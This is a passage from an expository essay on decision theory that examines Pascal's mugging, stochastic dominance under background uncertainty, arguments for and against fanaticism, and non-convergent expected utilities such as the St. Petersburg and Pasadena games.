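The same calculation gives an exact answer for the mugger. Suppose he asks for c, the agent assigns probability p to his delivering the prize, the background payoff has a Laplace distribution with scale b, and the prize is far larger than b. Let x be any overall payoff level.

If the agent refuses, they fall short of x when the background payoff is below x. If they pay, they fall short only when the mugger fails to deliver and the background is below x + c, because a delivered prize carries them past x almost whatever the background is. Paying is therefore at least as good at level x when

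(1 − p) × Pr ≤ Pr.

In the left tail of a Laplace distribution, lowering the cutoff by c multiplies the probability of falling below it by e^(−c/b), and nowhere else does the same step reduce that probability by a larger factor. The condition holds at every level, and paying dominates refusing, when

p ≥ 1 − e^(−c/b), which is roughly c/b when c is small compared with b.

This figure does not include the prize. For a finite prize V, the exact threshold is this figure divided by 1 − e^(−V/b), so once the prize is five times b, raising it to infinity lowers the threshold by less than 1 percent. Under expected utility on a linear scale, by contrast, each doubling of the prize halves the probability the mugger needs. A dominance-only agent who could already refuse the mugger can therefore still refuse him when he raises an already enormous prize.

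*Exceeding Expectations* concludes that an agent who follows only stochastic dominance resists manipulation. An expected utility maximizer whose utility is linear in the payoff can refuse the mugger only if the probability it assigns to the promise falls at least as fast as the promised payoff grows. The dominance-only agent can refuse as long as that probability eventually stays below the threshold, however slowly it falls and even if it never gets close to zero.

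The mugger does better by lowering his price, because halving it halves the probability needed to require payment. For a given probability p, the agent must pay anything up to about b × p. In Tarsney's calculation for an infinite reward, with p = 0.01 and b = 1,000, the agent must give up slightly more than 10 units for the chance.

In the running example, with b = 10⁹, a payment of 5 units is compulsory only if the agent gives the mugger's honesty a probability of at least 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 5,000 times the 10⁻¹² they actually give it. But if the mugger asks for 0.0005 units, refusing is irrational. The table shows how the largest compulsory payment depends on the spread of the background.

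| Scale b of the background | Highest price the agent must pay for a 10⁻¹² chance of 10¹⁵ units |
|---|---|
| 10⁹ | about 0.001 |
| 10¹² | about 1 |
| 10¹⁵ | about 632 |
| 10¹⁸ | about 999.5 |

If the background is wide enough, the agent has to give up almost the full 1,000 units that expected utility theory requires on a linear scale. Giving up 0.001 units may also be less trivial than it looks. If a unit is the value of one life, and a good charity can save a life for $5,000, then 0.001 units is worth $5, the amount that Yudkowsky's mugger demands.

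Background uncertainty can make payment impermissible when refusing has the higher expected value. With a Laplace background, however, refusing dominates only if p is no more than about (c/b) ÷ (e^(V/b) − 1). If the prize V is 100 times b, p must be below c/b divided by 10⁴³. The mugger can always promise enough to keep payment permissible, so this approach does not provide a rule against paying him.

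For a donor choosing between a sure benefit s and a long shot at an astronomical one, Tarsney estimates the threshold as s divided by the interquartile range of the background, to within a factor of about 2. Suppose the donor can either save 100 lives for certain or reduce the probability of human extinction by one in a billion, in a future that might hold 10⁵² lives. If the interquartile range is well above 10¹¹ lives, the long shot probably dominates. If the donor can reduce the probability by only 10⁻³⁰, the expected gain is still 10²² lives, but the background would have to be vastly wider before the donor had to choose the long shot.

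The lower limit on refusal also applies to many people who reject Tarsney's theory, because anyone who accepts that dominated options are impermissible must pay when paying dominates. Considering the offer in isolation, an agent who maximizes expected utility on a scale that rises with the total value of the world but levels off might turn down the mugger at almost any price. With a Laplace background, the same agent must pay once p reaches the threshold. Tarsney offers this as a more modest reading of his results, on which background uncertainty adds to standard decision theory rather than replacing it.

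### Why value elsewhere should matter

It seems odd that whether to hand over a wallet should depend on how many happy creatures live in distant galaxies, or on how well life went for the ancient Egyptians, since the agent can't affect any of them. Tarsney accepts that this is counterintuitive and tries to make it seem less so with a story.

Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist, and his life so far has been neutral. He has a single choice to make, between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10 percent chance of 1,500 happy years, with nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected value (150 years), but he won't face repeated gambles whose results could average out, so it seems he may choose either option.

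Tarsney then adds a box to the example. After Methuselah chooses, the box will draw a number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000, and add that many happy years to his life, or unhappy years if the number is negative. The gamble now dominates the sure thing. Methuselah might have chosen the sure thing because it guaranteed at least 100 happy years, but now it gives him only a 50 percent chance of that, and the gamble gives him about 50.2 percent. The gamble also gives him a higher chance of reaching any other total he might care about.

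Most people would probably agree that the box gives Methuselah a reason to gamble, even though his choice doesn't affect what it contains. For a utilitarian, the rest of the universe plays the same role as the box, since it doesn't matter morally whether the years belong to Methuselah or to strangers. Tarsney thinks the point also holds for non-utilitarians, as long as what an option yields and what happens elsewhere both contribute to how choiceworthy it is.

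The box also shows how the protection works. If the 1,500 years were replaced with a quadrillion, Methuselah would not have to give up his 100 sure years unless the chance of winning was at least about 1 percent.

The argument does not apply to agents who care about the difference they make and not about the total. Such a donor counts only the good that an option adds, so they leave out the box and the galaxies. They can correctly say that paying the mugger will almost certainly make things 5 units worse than refusing would have, whatever the rest of the universe is like. Tarsney would reply that when paying dominates, it gives the better chance of reaching any total they could name, but this doesn't matter to a donor who doesn't care about totals. However, this donor also loses the benefit of the theorems, so the dominance-only theory again lets them choose a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives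 over a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000.

People with narrower concerns fall somewhere in between. Someone who cares only about their own village, or only about their own life, is still quite uncertain how it will go apart from the present choice. But their background is much less spread out, which makes them harder to mug. With b = 10,000, dominance requires them to pay 5 units only if the mugger has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of being honest. But dominance also gives them less guidance about ordinary gambles whose stakes are large compared with b.

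(Hayden Wilkinson also appeals to background value, but in defence of fanaticism, the thesis that some prize is always large enough to make the gamble better, however small its chance.)

### Is the background independent of the mugger?

The theorems assume that the background payoff is independent of what the option yields. This is a reasonable approximation for most charitable donations. For example, the welfare of creatures in another galaxy is unrelated to whether a malaria programme works.

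It is much less obvious for the mugger. Yudkowsky's stranger claims powers from outside the Matrix, so if he is telling the truth, the galaxies are part of a simulation and most of what the agent believes about the rest of the universe is wrong. The worlds in which he can do what he says may be much better or much worse than the agent thought, even if the agent refuses.

Dependence between the mugger and the background can change the threshold a lot. Suppose that if the mugger is honest, the world is better by 10 × b whether or not the agent pays. The prize then arrives only in worlds that were already very good, where it does little to reduce the chance of a very bad total. With a Laplace distribution for the rest of the background, the probability needed for dominance rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the honest mugger's world is much worse than the agent expected, the needed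 probability falls, but by the Necessity Theorem it cannot fall much below half of c/b. Dependence can therefore help the agent much more than the mugger, and it makes c/b only a rough guide to offers from strangers with magic powers.

### Are the tails heavy enough, and how wide is the background?

Everything above depends on the tail condition. With a normal background, paying never dominates refusing unless the mugger is certain to deliver, no matter how wide the bell curve is. Far enough into the left tail, the density rises so steeply that losing even a small amount raises the probability of ending below a given total by more than the chance of the prize lowers it. Paying also fails to dominate if there is a worst possible total, because paying could then push the agent below it. Two agents who assign nearly the same probabilities to every likely total could therefore face different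 requirements, because they assign different probabilities to totals that neither expects.

*Exceeding Expectations* gives three reasons to accept heavy tails. One is that thin tails imply enormous confidence about hypotheses that nobody can tell apart. The agent would have to think the universe vastly more likely to contain some particular huge negative total than a total one unit lower, and to become even more confident as the totals grew. No evidence supports such distinctions.

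The second reason comes from cosmology. One standard way of assigning probabilities to the curvature of a finite universe implies that the probability density of its volume falls only as volume^(−5/3), far more slowly than an exponential. Curvature measurements are accurate to about one part in 10,000, so they cannot distinguish between the very large universes in the tail. If larger universes do not tend to have fewer creatures per galaxy, and the average life might be good or bad, total welfare has heavy tails on both sides.

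Finally, an agent who is unsure which distribution is right should average over the candidates, and far enough out, the candidate with the heaviest tail largely determines the average. Even a small credence in exponential tails is enough. This seems to me the strongest of the three arguments, because it requires only that the agent be modest about their own model. But it also means that whether the agent must pay depends on a theory they may consider very unlikely.

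It is less doubtful that the background is wide. About 10¹¹ humans and perhaps more than 10²¹ vertebrates have lived so far, and nobody knows whether the average vertebrate life has been worth living. Life elsewhere and people's many future choices add more uncertainty. A long run of such choices widens the background but cannot create heavy tails by itself. Tarsney concludes that the interquartile range for the value of the universe is at least on the order of 10⁹ lives, "and perhaps very much larger".

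At a scale of b = 10⁹, the agent in the running example has to pay only trifling sums, but the vertebrate figure alone could justify a scale of 10¹⁸ or more, at which the agent has to pay nearly everything that maximizing expected utility would require. The same uncertainty that keeps the theory from being too permissive about ordinary gambles therefore weakens its protection against remote ones. Tarsney anticipates and accepts this. He argues that the case for avoiding dominated options is far stronger than anyone's intuitions about tiny probabilities, so if a gamble that looks Pascalian turns out to be dominant, we have learned that we should take it. The reply is consistent, but it gives up the intuition in some of the cases that made people want a defence in the first place. The theory still provides a threshold that the mugger cannot lower by promising more. Unlike a fixed cutoff for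 negligible probabilities, this threshold changes with the price and with the agent's uncertainty.

### An infinite universe

The universe may well be infinite, and an infinite universe may contain infinite value and infinite disvalue whatever anyone does. The theorems assume a finite payoff added to a finite background, so they don't apply directly to this case. Tarsney grants that extending them would require a satisfactory way to rank infinite worlds, which philosophers do not have.

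Tarsney shows that dominance can still rank options in the simplest version of the problem. Suppose the world has a 45 percent chance of being infinitely good, a 45 percent chance of being infinitely bad, and a 10 percent chance of being finite, in which case one option yields 10 and another yields 11. Expected utility is undefined for both options, but the second stochastically dominates the first because the infinite outcomes are equally likely either way and 11 is better than 10. An agent who cannot change the probabilities of the infinite outcomes can ignore those outcomes and choose as if the world were finite. Tarsney argues that much the same holds for worlds that contain infinite amounts of both good and bad, if their value is treated as a single payoff that is incomparable with every finite one.

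The relevant p is therefore the chance that the mugger is honest given that the world is finite. If his powers are no more likely in an infinite world than in a finite one, the threshold of c/b is unchanged. If they are more likely in an infinite world, p is lower and the agent can refuse in more cases. This assumes that a finite prize makes no difference to the value of an infinite world. On a better theory of infinite worlds, saving a life would presumably improve even an infinite universe, and the agent would then need a new version of the theorems to decide how to respond to the mugger there.

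## Arguments that turn dominance into a reason to pay

Dominance on its own seldom requires an agent to pay the mugger. But several philosophers have derived fanaticism by combining it with other principles that look modest. If they are right, paying is better than refusing whenever the mugger names a large enough number, whatever he asks for and however unlikely he is to deliver. Anyone who accepts dominance but thinks that paying is no better than refusing must then reject one of the other principles.

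### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. Each later swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and predictably dies that night.

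Larger cuts in probability require fewer swaps. If each swap cuts the probability by 1 percent, going from certainty to one in a million takes n swaps, where 0.99ⁿ = 10⁻⁶. This gives n = ln(10⁻⁶) ÷ ln(0.99), or about 1,375. Another 1,375 swaps bring the probability down to the 10⁻¹² of the running example. An agent who starts with 5 units and thinks each swap is an improvement must conclude that a 10⁻¹² chance of 5 × 10²⁷⁵⁰ units is better than keeping the 5. The mugger can promise that much, since 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

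The argument needs only two premises: each swap is an improvement, and if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C (transitivity). Dominance can't justify the swaps, because the old ticket always has the better chance of paying something. A sceptic's best reply is to deny that every swap is an improvement. Wilkinson gives a version of the swapping argument in *In defence of fanaticism* and concedes that some people will see this denial as only a minor drawback.

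### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

Any theory that ranks gambles therefore has to be reckless, timid or intransitive. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a timid theory, however strictly one defines a "slight" cut in probability, there is some payoff and some slight cut in its probability that no increase in the payoff makes up for. On an intransitive theory, each swap is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

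Timidity is harder to accept than it sounds. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. The prize is then changed so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99 percent of the time and 999 lives the other 1 percent. The new raffle would statewise dominate the old one if the smaller prize were just one life larger. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the main prize by 10 and reducing the smaller prize by one life, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. An agent who thinks this is no better than the original raffle has to reject at least one of the changes, turning down a tenfold increase in the main prize to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one fewer life.

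Timid theories also tend to imply extreme risk aversion. If utility has almost levelled off by 10¹⁰ happy years, an agent may refuse to raise the prize for heads in a coin toss from 10¹⁰ years to 10⁸⁰ if doing so adds one second of misery on tails. Timid agents can also still favour long shots. Suppose that history has almost certainly gone so well that further benefits hardly raise utility. The agent may then prefer a project that helps a few people only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about a miserable past is true over one that helps everybody if the theory is false.

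Recklessness has its own problems, and dominance contributes to them. A reckless agent can start with any payoff x₀ and choose x₁ so that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, then x₂ so that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on forever, halving the chance each time. Suppose a gamble pays each prize xₙ, from x₁ onward, with probability 1/2ⁿ. By statewise dominance, it is at least as good as the 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ alone, which is better than the previous prize for certain. The gamble is therefore better than every prize it can pay. Beckstead and Thomas find it very plausible that anything better than every possible outcome of a gamble is better than the gamble, but this gamble would then have to be better than itself.

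By dominance, an agent who is reckless about huge finite payoffs must also be reckless about infinite ones. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets, which will certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. If fanaticism is true, the same tiny chance of some finite number of lives is better than saving one life for certain. Infinitely many lives are better still, so by dominance and transitivity the research is better than the bednets, however small its chance of success. Beckstead and Thomas worry that a civilization reasoning like this would spend nearly everything on a hopeless search for infinite value when it could have built a utopia.

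They say little about intransitivity, which has a large literature. An agent with intransitive preferences can accept every swap without preferring the last ticket to the first. But if the agent prefers the first ticket to the last, every ticket is worse than some other, so there is no best one to keep.

An agent who follows the dominance-only theory is timid, because the new ticket never dominates the old one in a swap considered in isolation. Background uncertainty makes the agent less timid. Suppose the agent counts happy years wherever they occur and has a Laplace background with a scale of 10⁹ years. The new ticket then dominates in each of the first ten swaps, but dominance gives no verdict on the eleventh. The agent can stop after the tenth swap with a 99 percent chance of 10 billion happy years, which seems sensible.

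### Lives in a distant galaxy

Another argument against timidity does rely on dominance, and Russell (2021) isolates its premises in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*. Suppose only the number of happy lives matters, and an agent can choose between two nearby options, X and Y. A distant galaxy, which the agent cannot affect, may also contain happy lives. The numbers here match a swap that cuts the probability by 1 percent and multiplies the payoff by 10.

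| | 99 percent of cases | 1 percent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9,000 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1,000 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 |
| X plus galaxy | 10,000 | 0 |
| Y plus galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 |

X gives a much higher chance of many more lives, so it stochastically dominates Y. The argument uses dominance only here. The next premise is separability: X is better than Y if and only if X plus the galaxy is better than Y plus the galaxy, whatever the galaxy contains. So a 99 percent chance of 10,000 lives is better than 1,000 lives for certain. The same construction works for every later swap, so adding transitivity gives fanaticism.

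Separability is the premise to deny, but denying it is uncomfortable. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, in some cases of this kind, a timid agent must deny that it is better to create a trillion times more lives with a trillion times greater probability, only because of people in a galaxy that nobody here can reach. A sceptic can reply that the galaxy in the table is relevant to the choice, because Y creates its 1,000 lives in exactly the cases where the galaxy is empty. Y therefore works as insurance against an empty universe, which an agent who cares about the total could reasonably want even though Y looks weak on its own.

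Russell's stronger reason to doubt separability is that it contradicts stochastic dominance when prospects have infinitely many outcomes. His proof adapts a result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. It uses a fair coin, tossed until it lands heads, and a bonus coin, tossed separately. Prospect W yields 2 lives if the first head comes on toss 1, 4 if on toss 2, 8 if on toss 3, and so on, whatever the bonus coin shows. Prospects X and Y depend on both coins.

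| | Bonus heads, toss 1 | Bonus heads, toss 2 | Bonus heads, toss 3 | Bonus tails, toss 1 | Bonus tails, toss 2 | Bonus tails, toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X plus Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X has a 1/2 chance of saving 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on, and Y has the same prospect. W has the same chances of 2, 4, 8, and so on, so it stochastically dominates both. Suppose one prospect plays out nearby and another in a distant galaxy. By separability, W in both places is better than X in one and W in the other, and that is better than X in one and Y in the other. But X and Y together yield exactly twice W in every state, so W in both places would have to be better than a combination that always yields the same total.

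We must therefore give up full separability, unless something besides the number of lives matters. The mugger's case depends heavily on what replaces it. We could keep separability only for prospects with finitely many outcomes. This removes the contradiction, but the argument from the distant galaxy uses only finite prospects, so that argument still leads to fanaticism. Or we could keep separability only when the distant lives are probabilistically independent of the local choice. This blocks the proof of the contradiction and the argument from the distant galaxy, since both rely on correlations. It also seems the more natural restriction, because the appeal of separability was that remote events have nothing to do with the choice. However, Wilkinson has an argument for fanaticism that needs only independent events.

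### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Suppose an agent must choose between a modest value v for certain and a gamble that yields an enormous value V with a tiny probability ε and nothing otherwise. The agent cares about the total value of the world, including life in ancient Egypt, but does not know how well life went there. Wilkinson's argument has four steps.

1. For some possible distributions of the value of ancient Egypt, the gamble plus Egypt stochastically dominates the sure thing plus Egypt, provided V is large enough. A Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least v/ε will do. To make a 10⁻¹² chance dominate a sure 5 units, the scale would be 5 trillion.
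2. If the agent found out exactly how well life went in Egypt, the uncertainty would disappear, and every possible payoff would simply include a known constant.
3. Adding the same constant to every payoff should not change which option is better. Wilkinson calls this Background Independence.
4. If the gamble would be no better than the sure thing whatever the agent discovered, it should be no better now.

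Step 1, the only step that uses dominance, implies that the gamble is better now. Step 4 implies that it must remain better given at least one possible discovery, and step 3 implies that it is then better with no background at all. Since v and ε could be anything, the conclusion is fanaticism.

Wilkinson presents the argument as two objections to people who reject fanaticism. If they give up Background Independence, the right choice today can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians actually were. If they keep it, the choice still depends on their uncertainty about the Egyptians. He adapts this Egyptology objection from population ethics, where critics make a similar point against the view that average welfare is what matters.

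The Indology objection targets anyone who rejects step 4. It replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley civilization, about which archaeologists have much more left to learn. An agent could spend years on research, knowing in advance that whatever they find, they will conclude that the gamble is no better than the sure thing. Yet until they finish, they must rank the gamble higher. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

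A defender of the dominance-only theory will accept that uncertainty about remote events can matter, as Tarsney does in the story of Methuselah and the box. The order of the argument also matters, because Tarsney's Necessity Theorem fixes the background and shows that the gamble doesn't dominate at long enough odds, while Wilkinson fixes the odds and shows that it does dominate given a wide enough background. Both results are correct, and an agent whose background is narrower than step 1 requires doesn't have to pay.

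The sceptic's best reply is to deny step 4, which is much easier for someone who claims only that refusing is permissible. On that view, once the research is complete, dominance no longer requires the agent to pay, but it doesn't forbid paying either. The agent can therefore pay today without going against any preference they will later be required to have. It is still strange that ignorance of the Indus Valley could make payment compulsory. But someone who believes that a well-informed agent must refuse is in a much worse position, because they have to pay today while knowing that whatever the research finds would make paying wrong.

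Russell argues that a reflection principle, a general principle behind step 4, is inconsistent with fanaticism. The gamble that is better than each of its own prizes shows why such a principle causes trouble. Suppose there are two independent copies of this gamble. Whatever prize one copy yields, a fanatic would prefer the unplayed other copy to that prize. If someone who would prefer an option whatever they learned must already prefer it, then the fanatic must prefer each copy to the other, which is inconsistent.

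Restricting the principle to finite prospects would remove this conflict but would also make the argument fail. If Egypt's value had only finitely many possible levels, one of them would be the lowest. An agent who gambled and lost could then end up with a total below any that the sure thing allows, so the gamble would not dominate. Russell finds that other restricted versions of separability and reflection do support fanaticism when combined with stronger assumptions, and he leaves the question open. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) defends the premises of an Egyptology argument against objections from Russell and Zach Goodsell.

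### Multiplying the stakes

Wilkinson also presses a dilemma based on scale. Suppose an agent thinks that no prize, however large, makes a 10⁻¹² chance of winning it better than a sure 5 units. If the agent thinks that some prize would make that chance better than a sure 0.001 units, multiplying both values by 5,000 gives a 10⁻¹² chance of an even larger prize against a sure 5 units, and the agent no longer ranks the chance higher. The ranking therefore changes when all the values grow in the same proportion, which violates a principle he calls Scale Independence. It is hard to see why the ranking should change if each extra life is worth as much as the last.

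The agent faces a different problem if it says that no prize at probability 10⁻¹² beats even the tiniest sure gain. There must then be two probabilities between 10⁻¹² and 1, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even the smallest gain at the higher one. Wilkinson concludes that the agent must rank a vast prize below a trivial one because the vast prize is imperceptibly less likely. He uses stochastic dominance and transitivity to show that the agent must face one problem or the other.

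The conclusion that the vast prize ranks lower needs a further assumption, that any two gambles are comparable, and Wilkinson says elsewhere that he does not assume this. For an agent who follows dominance alone, the vast prize has more upside and the trivial one a slightly better chance of paying anything, so neither is better. This agent never has to prefer the trivial prize. (The same agent, with a Laplace background of scale 10⁹, must give up 0.001 units for a 10⁻¹² chance of a vast prize but not 5 units. This doesn't violate Scale Independence, because multiplying the total payoffs by 5,000 multiplies the background as well, and with that wider background the 5 units become compulsory too.)

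### Dominance among moral theories

Even an agent who is fairly sure that value has an upper limit may not be certain of it. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who divides their confidence among several moral theories, each of which ranks gambles by the expectation of its own utility function. They add a principle that amounts to dominance with theories in the place of states: if every theory in which the agent has some confidence ranks A at least as high as B, and at least one ranks it higher, the agent should prefer A. Finally, they assume that the agent's own preferences also maximize the expectation of some utility function u. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that u is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

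u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every weight is positive. If even one of these functions has no upper limit, neither does u, and the agent must be reckless. An agent with 99 percent confidence in a bounded theory and 1 percent in total utilitarianism would still have to pay the mugger if he promised enough. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues on similar grounds that an appeal to bounded value cannot protect people who maximize expected value across moral theories. An agent would need to be certain that every unbounded theory is false, and it is hard to see what could justify that certainty.

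Dominance among theories is hard to fault, but it gives no verdict when the theories disagree about the mugger. The argument for paying depends mostly on the assumption that one utility function should govern both ordinary and moral uncertainty, and a sceptic can best resist the argument by denying that assumption. Some philosophers think an agent should just follow the theory they consider most likely. Baker takes the fanatical result as evidence against maximizing expected value across theories.

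### The circle in always refusing

An agent who rejects fanaticism might go further and say that rationality requires refusal. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues against this stronger view using only the weakest form of dominance.

He first observes that in real long shots, the chance of the good outcome is rarely zero to begin with. A voter's candidate might already have a 50 percent chance of winning, and voting raises it very slightly. Staying home to watch television makes the evening a little better whoever wins. A mugger could similarly claim that paying 5 units will raise humanity's chance of a magnificent future from 50 percent to 50 percent plus 10⁻¹². Someone who thinks it irrational to pay for a 10⁻¹² chance where there would otherwise be none would presumably think this payment irrational too. A thorough anti-fanatic therefore always prefers a large enough sure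 improvement to a small enough shift in probability, whatever the outcomes at stake.

To keep the table small, suppose there are three equally likely states and the anti-fanatic prefers 1 extra unit in every state to a shift of one third in probability.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The argument starts from payoffs of 0, 4 and 4 in three states. Option A raises the first payoff to 4 and leaves the others alone, while option B adds 1 to all three. The anti-fanatic prefers B to A because B's improvement is certain, and for the same reason prefers C to B and D to C. But A yields 4 for certain and D yields 3 for certain, so the anti-fanatic must also prefer A to D, which makes these preferences cyclic. With a million states instead of three, the same construction works for probability shifts of one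 in a million.

Tarsney uses dominance only to compare A with D, where it just requires preferring a better sure outcome to a worse one. He also assumes that every outcome can be improved at least slightly and that rational preferences are not circular. An anti-fanatic could deny the last assumption. If they ignore only probability shifts smaller than 10⁻¹⁵, the circle could have 10¹⁵ steps or more, and a mugger might need that many trades to exploit it. But Tarsney considers it a serious drawback to allow circular preferences at all, and suggests giving up the claim that refusal is required.

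The table does not establish fanaticism. Tarsney proves that an agent with transitive preferences who can compare every pair of prospects must prefer the shift in probability at some step, but even an agent with bounded utility meets this condition. He also doubts that a rational agent must be able to compare every pair. His preferred view allows incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical, so the agent may refuse a long shot without having to regard refusal as better.

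Such an agent can avoid ending up with D by treating each choice as a commitment. After swapping A for B and B for C, they rank C at least as high as A. Since A is better than D, they keep C rather than swap it for D. With a trillion states, they could choose the small sure gain almost a trillion times before they had to stop to remain consistent.

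## Unbounded payoffs

The mugger can choose his promise after the agent does the arithmetic. If utility is unbounded, then for any price c he asks and any positive probability p the agent gives him, some outcome is worth more than c/p, and he can promise that outcome. Suppose he asks for 5 units. If the agent sets p at 10⁻¹², he has to promise more than 5 × 10¹² units, and if the agent cuts p to 10⁻³⁰, he has to promise more than 5 × 10³⁰. A better use for the money, like the research project considered earlier, also only raises the amount he has to promise.

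An agent could multiply the value of each possible promise by its probability and add up the results. Whether this works depends on how fast the probabilities fall compared with how fast the values grow. If the nth promise is worth 2ⁿ units and has a probability of 1/4ⁿ, it adds 1/2ⁿ to the total, and the infinite list adds up to 1. If the nth promise is worth 4ⁿ units and has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, it adds 2ⁿ, and the total grows without limit.

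### Expected utilities that do not exist

Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that an agent cannot avoid this kind of divergence if it gives positive probability to enough hypotheses. The agent feeds a number into an unknown function, and its utility depends on the output. It gives positive probability to every computable function that fits its evidence. If its utility function is also computable, the expected utility of an input it has not yet tried converges if and only if utility is bounded.

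*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) covers agents that act and observe many times, as most agents do. Such an agent compares policies, which are complete plans for how to act given whatever it has seen. The paper's theorem rests on four assumptions.

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment.
2. A program can calculate, from the description of each such environment, a positive number that its probability does not fall below.
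3. Utility depends only on the sequence of the agent's perceptions.
4. Utility is computably unbounded, which means that a program can look at a finite stretch of perceptions and guarantee a minimum utility, with no limit on how high these guarantees go.

The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, and it is undefined for every policy if utility is computably unbounded below as well as above. Solomonoff induction, which Yudkowsky's reasoner uses, is the sort of method that meets the assumptions about probability.

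The proof lists all computer programs in order and defines B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before it stops. For any computable function f, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n. For each program that prints a number, there is an environment that runs the program and then gives the agent at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, so infinitely many of the environments each add 1 or more to the expected utility, and the sum cannot converge to a finite value. More evidence does not make it converge, because de Blanc constructs the environments to agree with everything the agent has seen so far.

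This problem arises even without a mugger. In the running example, paying came out 995 units ahead because the calculation included only two states. An agent who meets de Blanc's assumptions must also consider environments in which an even larger payoff follows only if the agent pays, and others in which it follows only if the agent refuses. Both groups contribute infinitely many terms of magnitude at least 1, with opposite signs, so even the difference between the two expected utilities is undefined. The agent can therefore no longer use expected utility to choose between paying and refusing.

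De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses or care about something other than its own perceptions. He admits that his assumption about perceptions is questionable, since people care about their families and not just about seeing them. But without that assumption, whether expected utility converges depends on the details of the utility function. Some unbounded, uncomputable utility functions also work because they grow slowly enough to keep every expectation finite. He considers a bounded utility function the simplest approach.

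### The St. Petersburg game

Dominance never adds up a series, so it still makes sense when expected utilities do not exist. The standard test case is the St. Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ units, so the prize is 2 for heads on the first toss, 4 for heads on the second, 8 for heads on the third, and so on. The expected payoff is

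½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. An agent whose utility is linear in units should therefore give up any finite amount for a ticket, even though half of all tickets pay 2.

Dominance gives no verdict between the ticket and a sure payment of 100. The sure payment guarantees at least 100, while the ticket pays that much only if the first six tosses all land tails, which has a 1 in 64 chance. But in that case the ticket pays at least 128, which is more than the sure payment. Dominance also gives no verdict for any other sure amount above 2, so a theory that uses only dominance permits an agent to sell the ticket for 3 units or buy it for a million.

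Background uncertainty narrows this range only slowly. With a Laplace background of scale b, the ticket stochastically dominates any sure amount up to about log₂ b, which is about 30 units when b is 10⁹ and about 60 when b is 10¹⁸. The ticket dominates a sure 100 only if b is about 10³⁰ or more. Each prize that is small compared with b adds about 1 unit to the sure amount the agent must give up for the ticket. Prizes much larger than b add almost nothing, for the same reason that the mugger gains almost nothing by raising an enormous promise.

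### What dominance can still rank

Suppose an improved ticket pays 1 unit more than the St. Petersburg ticket however many tosses it takes. Expected utility does not rank the improved ticket higher, because infinity plus 1 is still infinity, but dominance does. If both tickets depend on the same tosses, the improved one pays more in every state. If they depend on different coins, it still stochastically dominates, because changing the coin does not change the probability of each payoff. *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers, 2014) also holds that two options with infinite value need not be equally valuable.

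*Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) introduced the Pasadena game, which is harder because it mixes prizes with penalties. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The Altadena game adds 1 unit to every payoff.

| Tosses needed | Probability | Pasadena | Altadena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1 |
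| 3 | 1/8 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −3 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −10.67 | −9.67 |

Weighting the Pasadena payoffs by their probabilities gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. The terms sum to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, when added in this order. Adding the same terms in a different order, with two positive terms for every negative one, gives about 1.04. Nover and Hájek point out that the terms can be reordered to give any total, including plus or minus infinity. The game therefore has no expected utility. Easwaran (2008) reports in *Strong and weak expectations* that Terrence Fine showed that any value for the game is consistent with one standard set of axioms for decision theory.

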